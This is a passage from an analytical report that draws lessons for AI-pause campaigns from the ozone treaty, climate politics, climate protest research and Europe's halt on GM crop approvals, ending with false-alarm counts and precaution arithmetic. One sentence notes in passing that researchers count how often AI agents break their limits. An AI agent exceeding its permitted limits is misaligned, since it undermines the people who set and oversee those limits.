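| Molina and Rowland, June 1974 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 13 years 3 months |
| Antarctic ozone hole, May 1985 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 2 years 4 months |

The starting date for DDT is debatable. Carson quotes government scientists who said in 1950 that its hazard had very probably been underestimated, and counting from then would make the lag 19 years.

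Ozone policy moved quickly after the hole appeared, for several reasons. Anyone could understand a measured loss of a third of the ozone. Fewer than half a dozen large companies dominated CFC production, so negotiators knew whom to persuade, and chemists had identified possible substitutes years earlier. The substitutes' higher price hardly mattered to buyers. If a $500 refrigerator contained $2 worth of CFCs and the substitute cost ten times as much, the refrigerator's price would rise by $18, or less than 4%.

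### Does the ozone case fit AI?

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes an international institution for advanced AI and a ban on the largest training runs elsewhere, and cites the Montreal Protocol as a precedent. It says scientists discovered that CFCs were making the hole in the ozone layer and countries then agreed to phase them out. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists clear scientific consensus among the conditions that made the protocol work. Both simplify the history, since the cause of the hole was still in dispute when negotiators met in 1987. The protocol is therefore not a model for waiting for consensus about AI.

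But the negotiators had a mechanism that chemists had tested and an ozone hole that instruments had measured. Researchers can count how often an AI agent breaks its limits, but no instrument measures how close anyone is to losing control of AI. The break-in at Hugging Face was the closest AI equivalent of the ozone hole so far, and people disagreed about what it showed. The ozone hole was also found while there was still time to act, whereas an equally clear signal from AI might come too late if the pessimists are right.

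A bigger difference is the availability of substitutes. People used CFCs for what they did, such as cooling refrigerators, and other gases could do the same job. With AI, the general capability that customers pay for may be what makes a system dangerous. Narrow systems could replace general ones for some purposes, such as reading medical scans, but not for someone who wants a machine that can do any office job. Substitutes can also cause new problems. MAGIC calls the gases that replaced CFCs safer, which is true for ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut them as well.

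The AI industry most resembles the CFC industry in its small number of producers. Only a few companies can train the most capable models, and fewer still can make the chips. A company with better safety methods than its rivals might want strict rules, as DuPont did once it expected to profit from them. DuPont's motive was partly selfish, but the treaty still protected the ozone layer, so a rule is not necessarily bad because a company would gain from it. The comparison is weaker for published models. Customers who used up their CFCs needed a factory to make more, whereas anyone can copy a published model, and closing the company that made it would not remove the copies.

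Rivalry between states is the hardest obstacle to a similar agreement on AI. The ozone negotiators faced commercial rivalry. European producers suspected that DuPont supported limits because it had secretly developed a substitute, and DuPont wanted assurances that the treaty would not favour its European competitors. But no military feared that the limits would make its country lose a war. The EPA estimated that the benefits to Americans, mainly from avoided skin cancer, would far exceed the cost of the cuts. The United States therefore had a reason to act even if others did not, and the treaty's limits on trade with countries outside it gave those countries a reason to join. A government that believes advanced AI will determine which country is more powerful, however, expects to lose by stopping development alone.

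## Climate change: a warning that divided the parties

In June 1988, nine months after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a US Senate committee that the planet was warming and that he was 99% confident this was not a natural fluctuation. At the time, the issue was not associated with either party. George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president that year, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". By the time Donald Trump put the fear of AI in the same category as climate change, Republicans and Democrats had disagreed about the climate for most of two decades.

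### From Hansen's testimony to binding limits

Scientists had known since the nineteenth century that carbon dioxide traps heat. In 1979 a National Academy of Sciences panel estimated that doubling the amount in the air would warm the world by 1.5 to 4.5°C. Hansen therefore had good evidence for his warning about the future. His claim that the warming was already detectable was bolder, and many colleagues thought he was too sure of it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists review the evidence for governments, reached a similar conclusion only in 1995, and worded it more cautiously.

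| Rule | Date | Time since Hansen's testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Finland's carbon tax, the first national one | January 1990 | 1½ years |
| UN climate convention, with no binding cuts | June 1992 | 4 years |
| Kyoto Protocol, with binding cuts for rich countries | December 1997 | 9½ years |
| Kyoto Protocol takes effect, without the United States | February 2005 | 16½ years |
| First US federal limits on greenhouse gases from cars | April 2010 | nearly 22 years |

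The Kyoto Protocol seems quick compared with the Montreal Protocol, which came 13 years after the first warning about CFCs. But Kyoto's targets would cut rich countries' emissions by only about 5%, and the United States, then the largest emitter, never joined.

Climate action faced obstacles besides the claim that the danger was exaggerated. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution opposing any treaty that set limits for rich countries but not for developing ones, or that would seriously harm the American economy. A senator could believe everything Hansen had said and still vote for it. The objection to exempting developing countries resembles the one about China and AI. Fossil fuels also supplied more than four fifths of America's energy, and replacing them would cost far more than replacing $2 worth of gas in a refrigerator.

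### What Exxon's scientists calculated

Exxon, the largest American oil company, employed its own climate scientists. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) examined every known forecast of warming that these scientists had reported between 1977 and 2003. Most of the 16 forecasts came from models that Exxon's staff had built or run, and the rest came from outside research. A forecast counted as accurate if the gap between its trend and the measured one was small enough to be statistical noise.

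Ten of the 16 forecasts passed. Some were alternative scenarios from the same graph, and counting each graph or table only once makes it 10 out of 12. These two counts give the paper's headline range of 63–83%. On average, Exxon's scientists expected 0.20°C of warming per decade, and academic and government scientists expected 0.19°C.

A vague forecast passes such a test more easily, so Supran and colleagues also gave each forecast a skill score. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and one that does no better than assuming no warming scores zero. Exxon's forecasts averaged 67%, while the three scenarios Hansen showed the Senate scored between 38% and 66%. Hansen's were too warm partly because he expected more greenhouse gases than people emitted, including CFCs, which the Montreal Protocol restricted.

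The company's leaders described the science very differently in public. A 1988 internal memo proposed that Exxon "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. In 1997 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that some of the "prophets of doom" had predicted an ice age in the 1970s. Only about 14% of the climate papers published between 1965 and 1977 predicted cooling, and an Exxon scientist had told the company's managers in 1977 to expect warming. Raymond's successor, Rex Tillerson, called climate models "not competent" in 2013.

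The Rockefeller Family Fund, which has also paid for journalists to investigate Exxon, helped fund Supran and colleagues, and two of the three researchers have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies. But other researchers can compare the forecasts with measured temperatures. The slogan "Exxon knew" is also misleading because it suggests that the science was secret. Five of the 12 documents were scientific publications that anybody could read. The company was hiding that its own scientists agreed with mainstream climate science.

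That agreement is strong evidence against the claim that climate scientists exaggerated to win grants. Exxon stood to lose a great deal if the warming was real, yet its scientists found about as much warming as other scientists did.

It is harder to say how much the company's public denials delayed legislation. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, gives campaigns like Exxon's a central role. A critical essay in Asterisk counters that uncertainty was always a reason to cut emissions, since people can insure against three or four degrees of warming without knowing exactly how bad it would be. The logic is sound, because an uncertain forecast may turn out too low as well as too high. But a company would be unlikely to plan to emphasise uncertainty if it expected voters and politicians to reason that way.

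### Twelve arguments for waiting

People can also accept that a danger is real and still argue against doing much about it. Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues (2020), in *Discourses of climate delay*, describe 12 such arguments. They sort them into four groups, each of which gives a negative answer to a different question:

| Group | Question | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect responsibility | Is it our job to act? | Individuals should change their habits; other countries emit more; others will take advantage of whoever goes first |
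| Push non-transformative solutions | Are big changes necessary? | New technology will solve it; oil and gas companies are part of the solution; we already have ambitious targets; measures should be voluntary |
| Emphasise the downsides | Is action worth the cost? | The poor will pay; prosperity depends on fossil fuels; a policy must wait until everyone accepts it |
| Surrender | Is it still possible? | Society cannot change that much; it is already too late |

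People can make any of these arguments without calling the warning exaggerated. A government can accept everything the scientists say and still delay action, much as the European Union postponed its rules on high-risk AI.

Lamb and colleagues drew up the list from their own experience as researchers, then refined it using news articles and testimony to the Massachusetts legislature. They did not measure how common the arguments are or whether the arguments delay climate action. They accept that many contain some truth and that people may make them in good faith.

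The British politician Nigel Farage objected to closing factories in a country that produces 1.8% of the world's carbon dioxide. He was right that Britain could not stop global warming alone, and calling such an argument a "discourse of delay" doesn't answer it. But if the world consisted of 50 countries that each produced 2%, every one of them could make the same argument, and none would act. The worry about going first is also a real problem, which the conditional pause in AI development is meant to solve.

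Campaigners can also delay climate action. In *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay*, Stern (2020) adds three arguments that people make for climate action but that can hold it back. One is insisting on transforming society at the expense of smaller steps.

### How the parties moved apart

Before the Kyoto conference of 1997, Republicans and Democrats held similar beliefs about climate change. The Breakthrough Institute's *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization* cites Gallup polls in which the gap between the parties in the share of people who worried a great deal about it grew from 14 percentage points in 2000 to 49 in 2017. The scientific evidence became stronger over those years, so it can't explain why Republicans became more sceptical.

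The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula, who wrote that essay, doubt that Republicans learned their scepticism from news reports that gave deniers equal time. They found that people and groups who denied the science appeared in at most 25% of news articles on climate change between 1984 and 2014. Of the articles they read closely, only 8% treated the two sides as equals or leaned towards the deniers. Republican politicians seldom appeared in this coverage either, and during George W. Bush's presidency fewer than 20% of their messages cast doubt on the science.

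Democrats appeared far more often, at times in over half of the stories, and at least 90% of their messages supported climate science or climate policy. In 2007, the year after his film *An Inconvenient Truth* came out, the former Democratic vice-president Al Gore featured in more than half of Fox News stories about the climate. The elite cues described earlier came from politicians people trust. Merkley and Stecula argue that people also respond to cues from politicians they distrust, by moving towards the opposite view.

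In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism and used software to track what politicians said in the news. Scepticism among Republicans tended to rise after Democratic messages became more common. The researchers then ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans. Republicans who read that Democratic politicians endorsed climate science reported more sceptical views afterwards.

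The experiment shows that such a backlash can happen, but not that it caused most of the split. Its participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and do not represent the country. The polls are hard to interpret because Democrats talk most about the climate when Congress is considering a bill, which is also when the bill's opponents campaign hardest. A count of newspaper and television stories misses talk radio, where many conservatives heard the science mocked. The Breakthrough Institute acknowledges that the industry's campaign may have influenced Republican politicians, even if it rarely reached voters directly. By Barack Obama's second term, more than 40% of Republican messages opposed climate science or climate policy.

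The evidence is better for the broader point that politicians drove the split. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared two subjects on which many conservatives reject the scientific consensus. Conservatives who followed the news closely were more likely to doubt climate change, but following the news made no difference to their views on evolution. If a general distrust of science were to blame, following the news should have had more similar effects on the two.

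A warning can lose support because of who repeats it. Gore's film gave a broadly accurate account of the science, but it also signaled to Republicans that climate change was a Democratic cause.

### Did the scientists exaggerate?

Sceptics have called climate scientists alarmists since the 1980s. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) compared the IPCC's forecasts with what had happened since, and concluded that scientists were more likely to underestimate climate change than to exaggerate it. In 2001, for instance, the IPCC predicted that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Arctic sea ice also shrank faster in summer than the models had predicted.

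Brysse and colleagues call this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". They argue that scientists value restraint, want stronger evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one, and are more afraid of crying wolf than of warning too late. The IPCC's 2007 report is an example. The ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica had begun to flow into the sea faster than models could explain. The report's writers could not agree on how to forecast this, so they left any further acceleration out of their main estimate, a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates as high as two metres.

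Scientists have also been criticized when a danger they warned about didn't occur. In February 1992, NASA researchers warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. They had found high levels of the chlorine compound that destroys ozone, but the late winter was unexpectedly warm and no hole appeared. The Washington Times accused them of creating panic for ideological reasons, and one government scientist hinted that it was "Chicken Little research". NASA decided to issue no more press releases on the subject until it had "a complete story to tell". In 2011, after an unusually long cold spell, the Arctic lost about as much ozone as the Antarctic does in some years. The 1992 warning said only that a hole might open, so the mild winter didn't make it an exaggeration.

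The evidence for understatement is not overwhelming. Many of the reviews that Brysse and colleagues cite use the same data on sea level and ice, and they agree that the IPCC's first report, in 1990, predicted too much warming. Another of their examples, that carbon dioxide emissions were following the IPCC's highest scenarios in the 2000s, is weaker now because emissions have since grown more slowly. Some of the newest climate models also produce more warming than the historical record supports, and the IPCC gave them less weight in its 2021 report. When an opinion piece in the New York Times claimed that scientists had badly underestimated climate change, a Harvard researcher told Science Feedback, a fact-checking site, that scientists' projections had been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s.

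The worst predictions concerned the consequences of warming, and many came from people speaking to the public:

- In 2000 a British climate scientist told The Independent that within a few years snowfall in Britain would become "a very rare and exciting event".
- The IPCC's 2007 volume on impacts said Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The claim had no proper scientific source, and the panel withdrew it in 2010.
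- In 2009 Gore cited a 75% chance that the Arctic Ocean would be free of ice in some summer months within five to seven years. The scientist he credited disowned the figure, and the ocean has never been ice-free since.
- In 2019 Roger Hallam, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, said science predicted the deaths of six billion people this century. No scientific body had predicted that.

Two researchers at Carnegie Mellon University collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since 1970. The dates of 48 had passed by the end of 2020 without the catastrophe. Predictions made before 2000 put the disaster 22 years away on average, and later ones 21 years. This record is good evidence that people who make such predictions tend to exaggerate. But we can learn little from it about the IPCC's temperature forecasts, which different people made by different methods and which mostly came true.

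Someone who hears both kinds of claim on the same news programme may not know which to trust. Hallam's figure of six billion deaths made it easier for sceptics to dismiss the IPCC, which had made no such claim.

### What protest does to public opinion

Climate protesters have marched, gone on school strike, blocked roads and thrown soup at the glass over a Van Gogh. Researchers disagree about whether the more disruptive actions help. Part of the dispute is over the radical flank effect, in which a movement's radicals raise or lower support for its moderates.

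In "The Activist's Dilemma" (2020), Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff reported six experiments. Participants learned about protests for causes such as animal rights or banning abortion, and the researchers varied how extreme the protesters' actions were. People supported a movement less if its members blocked a highway or vandalised property. In five of the six experiments they also supported the cause itself less. They thought the extreme actions were immoral and no longer identified with the people taking them. The dilemma is that these actions also attract the attention a movement needs.

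Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg then studied how radical groups affect support for moderate ones. In two experiments with 2,772 people, published in 2022, participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement, either animal rights or climate. The description of the moderate group never changed. People supported the moderate group more when the other group used tactics such as destroying property, apparently because the moderates looked reasonable by comparison. Radical aims alone did not increase support.

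In November 2022, members of the British group Just Stop Oil climbed the gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic on several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after the protests and published the results in 2024. Support for Friends of the Earth, a long-established moderate organisation, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were more likely to have become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. Support for climate policies did not measurably change.

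That study had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard about the protests. A United Nations climate summit opened in Egypt that week, and news of it, rather than the Just Stop Oil protests, could have improved opinions of Friends of the Earth.

Johannes Brehm and Henri Gruhl avoided some of these problems in a 2024 study of Germany. They compared people who happened to be interviewed for a long-running national survey just before a climate protest with others interviewed just after one. Chance largely decided who fell into which group, so the two should otherwise have been similar. Among 24,535 respondents, concern about climate change was on average 1.2 percentage points higher after a protest. Concern did not clearly fall in any part of the population.

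These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. A driver stuck behind a blockade can dislike the people sitting in the road, think better of an organisation that only writes letters, and worry more about the climate because it has been in the news all day. Something like this may have happened in Germany. The pollster More in Common found that support for the climate movement there fell from 68% to 34% between 2021 and 2023, while activists were gluing themselves to roads. High energy prices and a quarrel over a law on home heating may explain part of that fall.

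Feinberg and colleagues' finding that support for the cause itself falls is harder to reconcile with the German finding. Their participants read about a single protest and gave their opinions immediately, with little other information. Most Germans already had an opinion about the climate, so one more blockade could remind them of it without changing it.

### From opinion to law

Even a real change in opinion may not produce a law. In 2009 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 212 for a bill to limit greenhouse gases, but the Senate, where it would have needed 60 votes, never voted on it. In 2022 the Democrats passed the largest climate law in American history without a single Republican vote. It relied on subsidies rather than limits, and in 2025 a Republican Congress ended many of the subsidies early. Support from both parties might have prevented that, but an increase of one or two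 points in public concern could not have.

The influence of protest on climate policy is less clear in Britain. Just Stop Oil wanted the government to stop licensing new oil and gas fields. The Labour Party adopted that policy in 2023 and won the general election a year later. Just Stop Oil claimed success when it ended its campaign in 2025, but Labour had other reasons for the policy and did not want to be linked with the protesters. The protests had a clearer influence on the Public Order Act of 2023, which made it a crime for protesters to lock themselves to objects or to each other if this could cause serious disruption.

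Protesters can sometimes put pressure on politicians without persuading the public. In September 2023, Extinction Rebellion began blocking a motorway in The Hague every day, demanding an end to fossil fuel subsidies. After about a month, the Dutch parliament asked the government to plan how it could phase them out, and the blockades stopped. Parliament had only requested plans, not passed a law, but an opinion poll would not have measured even that result.

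### Would the same hold for AI?

Stop AI's blockades could help PauseAI in the way Just Stop Oil may have helped Friends of the Earth only if people knew that both groups existed and could tell them apart. Around nine in ten Britons had heard of Just Stop Oil, and Friends of the Earth had been campaigning for half a century. If, say, one person in ten has heard of Stop AI and the effect shrinks in proportion, it would be about 0.3 points (2.6 × 0.1 / 0.9), even if Just Stop Oil caused the whole rise of 2.6 points. That is too small for a survey of that size to detect. Among people who can't tell the groups apart, the blockades could instead reduce support for PauseAI.

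The German result depends on protests getting climate change into the news. A march of a few hundred people rarely gets AI into the news, and Coxon's resignation was far more effective at doing so. Brehm and Gruhl found the largest increases in concern when it had been low, whereas most Americans already think AI is developing too fast. Protest might still make the issue matter more to them, or raise concern about extinction in particular, but nobody has published a comparable test of AI protests.

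AI protesters also differ from most climate protesters in targeting a handful of companies whose own staff share some of their fears. A blockade could make those employees more willing to speak up or more reluctant to be seen agreeing with the protesters, and either effect could matter more than any change in public opinion. None of these experiments measured how a company's employees respond to a protest.

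The evidence on party cues may apply to AI more easily, because it concerns voters in the same two parties. Climate activists already help to run some AI protests, and Democrats campaigned against data centres in 2026. If slowing AI comes to look like a Democratic cause, Merkley and Stecula's results suggest that further speeches by Democrats would drive Republicans away, even if the speeches were accurate. A Republican who thinks AI is dangerous could then do more by speaking up than another Democrat could.

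## Genetically modified crops and the question of false alarms

In the late 1990s, European campaigners got governments to stop approving genetically modified (GM) crops, a new technology that large companies were eager to sell. PauseAI wants something close to this for AI. Scientists make GM crops by altering a plant's genes directly, often by adding a gene from another species. Reviewers have since found no good evidence that eating these crops harms anyone, so the campaign is also a reason to ask how often warnings turn out to be false.

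### How Europe stopped approving GM crops

Scientists gave the first warning in 1974, when the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues asked researchers to hold off on certain gene-splicing experiments until they knew more about the risks. The European Community adopted binding rules on releasing GM organisms in 1990, before its farmers grew any GM crops commercially. Makers of DDT and CFCs could sell their products until a government stopped them, but a company with a GM crop needed permission first. Opponents could therefore block the crop by persuading governments to withhold approval, without having to win a ban.

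In March 1996, after years of insisting that beef was safe, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with "mad cow disease". American GM soybeans began arriving that year, and exporters had mixed them with ordinary ones, so shoppers could not avoid them. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep. People now had less trust in official assurances about food, although neither the cattle disease nor the sheep involved GM crops. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition to GM crops rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain.

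The evidence that GM food was harmful was weak. In August 1998 the biochemist Árpád Pusztai said on British television that GM potatoes had stunted the growth of rats and weakened their immune systems. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, judged his experiment too flawed to support any conclusion. It was reasonable to ask for longer studies, but people who said that GM food was poisoning shoppers were exaggerating by the standard used throughout this report, because they claimed more than anyone had evidence for.

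Campaigners blocked ships, tore up test fields and pressured supermarkets. The British chain Iceland dropped GM ingredients in March 1998, and the other big chains had followed by the spring of 1999. The chains gave up little by doing so, since GM crops saved farmers money but offered shoppers no noticeable benefit. Field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. In 2000 an English jury acquitted 28 Greenpeace activists who had damaged a field of GM maize, a more lenient verdict than Wynd Kaufmyn received for blocking OpenAI's door.

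European governments approved no new GM products between October 1998 and May 2004, when approvals resumed with a sweet maize for import. At a meeting in June 1999, Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would hold up approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. ASIL's *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report* describes the dispute behind this declaration. The five countries had enough votes to keep an application from getting a majority, and the European Commission did not force any through. Lawyers call the halt "de facto" because nobody formally adopted a ban.

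### The trade ruling and the rules that remain

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. The European Commission denied that there was a moratorium and pointed to more than 30 approved GM products, some approved as recently as January 2006, according to CORDIS's *WTO panel rules EU moratorium on GMOs was illegal* (2006). Approvals from 2006 do not rebut a complaint about the years before 2003. In September 2006 a WTO panel found that a general moratorium had existed from June 1999 to August 2003 (WTO, 2006).

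The ruling was narrower than the complainants' victory suggests. USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, the American government's account, describes the breach as "undue delays" in deciding applications. The EU remained free to keep strict rules. Lieberman and Zito add in *Contested frames* that the panel imposed no sanctions, and that four years later GM food was still hard to find in European shops, which no trade panel could order to stock it.

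Since 2004 sellers in the EU have had to label food if more than 0.9% of an ingredient is GM. Since 2015 national governments have been able to ban the growing of an approved GM crop without showing that it is dangerous, and more than half of them have done so. European farmers grow less than 0.1 million hectares of GM crops a year, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. But Europe still imports millions of tonnes of GM soy to feed its livestock, so the campaign against GM crops did more to keep them out of European fields and shops than out of the food supply.

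In June 2026 the EU loosened the rules for newer techniques such as gene editing, which can change a plant's own genes without adding any from another species. According to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026), there will be two categories:

- Category 1 plants have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. After a check, regulators will treat them much like ordinary plants.
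- Category 2 plants have more complex changes. They still need a risk assessment, an authorisation and a label, and national governments may ban growing them.

A plant that tolerates herbicides or makes its own insecticide cannot be in category 1, however small the change. Most of the GM crops that Europeans protested against had these traits. Plants with genes from unrelated species remain under the 2001 law, according to the European Commission's *New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)*. Most of the new provisions apply from July 2028 (Shaw, 2026).

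### Were the protesters wrong?

The best evidence suggests that warnings about the safety of eating genetically modified (GM) crops were false alarms. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed about 900 studies and found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops then on sale were riskier to eat than non-GM crops. It also compared disease rates in North America, where people had eaten GM food for about 20 years, with those in western Europe, where people had eaten little of it. It found no pattern in cancer, obesity, kidney disease or allergies that GM food would explain. Such comparisons could miss a small or slow effect, but a large one would probably have shown up.

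The committee was less reassuring about farming. Weeds had evolved resistance to the herbicide that many GM crops tolerate, which the committee called a major agricultural problem. It also found no sign that GM crops had made American yields grow faster.

The most serious accusation against the protesters concerns golden rice, which contains added genes for beta-carotene, a substance the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds and kills many children in poor countries. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost about 1.4 million years of life over a decade because of the delay in approving golden rice. In 2013 Britain's environment secretary, Owen Paterson, called opponents of the rice "wicked". In 2016 more than 100 Nobel laureates urged Greenpeace to end its campaign, and asked how many poor people had to die before it counted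 as a "crime against humanity".

The estimate holds only if the rice was ready near the start of that decade. The first version, from 2000, had very little beta-carotene, and an improved version with up to 23 times as much came only in 2005. Breeders then struggled to put the trait into local varieties without losing yield. Opponents also added to the delay. Activists wrecked a trial in the Philippines in 2013, and a court there revoked the growing permit in 2024, three years after regulators had approved the crop. So protest probably caused some deaths, but far fewer than one would calculate by blaming it for the whole delay.

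Many opponents also had objections that would have applied even if GM food was perfectly safe to eat. Three companies, Monsanto, Syngenta and Aventis, sold about half the world's GM seed in the late 1990s. Farmers who bought patented seed generally had to agree not to replant what they harvested, and shoppers had eaten GM soy before anybody asked them whether they wanted to.

The law of 2026 meets some of these objections. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026) reports that it includes safeguards against market concentration and for farmers' right to save and replant seed. The law does less for consent. Bags of category 1 seed must carry a label, which lets farmers choose, but most shoppers have no such choice because food made from the crop needs no GM label.

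### What the campaign implies for an AI pause

Charlie Harrison, a researcher who has taken part in several AI protests, studied the European campaign in 2023 to see what AI protesters could learn from it. He wanted to know whether protest could bring about an AI pause in the United States within about five years. He spent 70 to 80 hours on the history and surveyed six historians, then spent about ten more hours on research into social movements. He disclosed his involvement in the protests and said he had tried to limit its influence.

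He concluded that it was possible but difficult. He thought the campaign had shown that small groups can attract a lot of coverage, a rich industry can lose, and opinion can shift within three years without any disaster. He advised AI protesters to talk about injustice more than probabilities, ally with artists, and leave chip factories alone. He saw the main obstacle as the lack of politicians in power who wanted a pause, whereas Green parties had sat in several European governments.

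Harrison's doubt that AI companies were lobbying as heavily as biotechnology companies is now dated. Biotechnology companies spent over $140 million in the United States between 1998 and 2003, and Leading the Future alone has since started with more than $100 million. Harrison was more accurate about "trigger events", the shocks that suddenly bring people to a cause. He thought a symbolic act by AI researchers might be enough, and Jacob Coxon's resignation came close to that.

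The bigger difficulty is that Europeans got what they wanted even though the technology went ahead elsewhere, as a town does when it refuses a data centre. That kind of success would not comfort someone who fears extinction. Harrison acknowledges that GM crops had little geopolitical importance and that AI may need an international agreement. But he thinks the United States could impose a temporary pause by itself because it controls computing hardware, though he does not discuss whether it should.

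In a second study, he looked at six technologies that people had restrained and estimated how much protest had raised the chance of it:

| Technology | What happened | Rise in its probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | Harvard researchers shelved a test flight in Sweden | 30–60 |
| Nuclear weapons | President Reagan moved towards arms control | 20–40 |
| Fossil fuels | Britain adopted stricter emissions targets in 2019 | 40–70 |
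| Nuclear power | Germany closed its reactors | 10–30 |
| CFCs | Governments banned some uses in the late 1970s | 5–25 |
| GM crops | Europe stopped approving them | 30–50 |

These are rough guesses, based on two to five hours of reading per case, and Harrison says he is unsure of them. He first calculated them by subtracting from 100% the chance that the restraint would have happened anyway. He changed the definition after a reader pointed out that an event can happen without having been certain. He picked technologies that somebody had managed to restrain, so the table can't show how often protest fails.

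Harrison set aside the question of whether the protesters were right. When another reader complained about this, he agreed that Europe had over-regulated GM crops. Protest seems to have worked about as well against GM crops as against real dangers, so it is important to know how often warnings are false.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The best-known attempt to count false alarms is Hansen and Tickner's chapter for the European Environment Agency, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. The agency's first volume on early warnings had contained only cases where governments acted too late. Its editors had invited industry to send examples of needless precaution but received none they thought suitable.

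Hansen and Tickner therefore went looking for them. They searched the literature and interviewed experts, a method described earlier by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, and found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They accepted a case only if a government had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk was absent. Four of the 88 passed:

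| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| No government acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Precaution against one risk creates another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

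American officials required warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener, after it gave rats bladder cancer in a way that apparently doesn't happen in people. They were slow to allow food to be irradiated to kill germs, though irradiated food proved safe to eat. In 1971 they had farmers plant extra maize against a blight that did not return in force, and in 1976 they vaccinated 40 million people against a swine flu that never spread.

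Hansen and Tickner found four false alarms among 88 cases, or 4.5%, and conclude that "fear of false positives is misplaced". But that figure can't be applied to warnings in general, because the 88 cases are the ones that critics of regulation chose to complain about, mostly in four books or collections. Nobody knows how many other warnings there were or how they turned out. The critics even listed global warming and the ozone hole, so their list reflects their own views more than the reliability of warnings.

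The definition also excludes many warnings that were wrong. The false claim that the MMR vaccine (against measles, mumps and rubella) causes autism frightened parents into leaving children unprotected, but it doesn't count as a false alarm here because no government restricted the vaccine. If all 11 warnings that governments ignored and all 32 unresolved ones were false, false alarms would total 47 out of 88, or 53%. That assumption is extreme because some of those dangers were real, but the list is compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from 5% to about half.

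A danger can also be both real and exaggerated. Hansen and Tickner count acid rain as a real risk because it damaged some sensitive mountain forests in the eastern United States, although most forests showed no known harm. This damage refutes the claim that there was no danger, but it doesn't settle whether the people who warned of dying forests everywhere overstated the danger.

The two researchers who sorted the cases leaned towards precaution, and they admit that others might sort some differently. They classed GM crops as unresolved, along with the fear that pollen from GM maize was killing monarch butterflies, although field studies had found in 2001 that the danger to the butterflies was negligible. The standard of proof they cite is also very hard to meet, as the World Health Organization's cancer agency had placed only one substance in its category for those that probably do not cause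 cancer.

### When precaution pays

Hansen and Tickner were defending the precautionary principle. Under the version governments agreed at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty "shall not be used as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures" where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. According to Gee's *More or less precaution?*, many laws and constitutions now include the principle. The WTO panel on GM crops declined to decide its legal status. PauseAI asks for a stronger version, which forbids an activity until someone has shown it to be safe.

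The Rio version does not specify how likely a danger must be to justify a precaution. A simple rule is to take a precaution when it costs less than the expected loss it would prevent. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L that otherwise happens with probability p, it is worth taking when p × L > C, or p > C/L.

In 1976 American officials expected vaccination against swine flu to cost $135 million, and the flu pandemic of 1957 had cost the country $7 billion. C/L was therefore about 2%, which means vaccination was worthwhile if the probability of a pandemic was above about 2%. If the vaccine could prevent only half of the loss, that threshold doubles to about 4%. Lawsuits and compensation brought the programme's final cost to around $224 million, which raises the threshold to between 3% and 6%. The officials had good reason to put the probability well above that, because they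 believed that a major epidemic had followed every appearance of a new flu strain. The alarm proved false, but the decision to vaccinate was not foolish given what they knew.

They might still have done better by making the vaccine and storing it until the flu spread, as one adviser suggested. That would have avoided injecting millions of people with a vaccine that gave a few of them a paralysing nerve disease. His colleagues thought distribution would take too long. The rule compares a precaution with doing nothing, so a precaution can satisfy it and still be worse than a third option.

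Good precautions can also produce many false alarms. Suppose there are 20 unrelated dangers, each with a 5% chance of causing a $50 billion loss that $1 billion would prevent. All 20 precautions are worth buying, because each would break even at a 2% chance of loss. On average, 19 of them will turn out to have been unnecessary, and the public will have spent $20 billion to avoid $50 billion of damage. A high rate of false alarms does not by itself show that people are too cautious.

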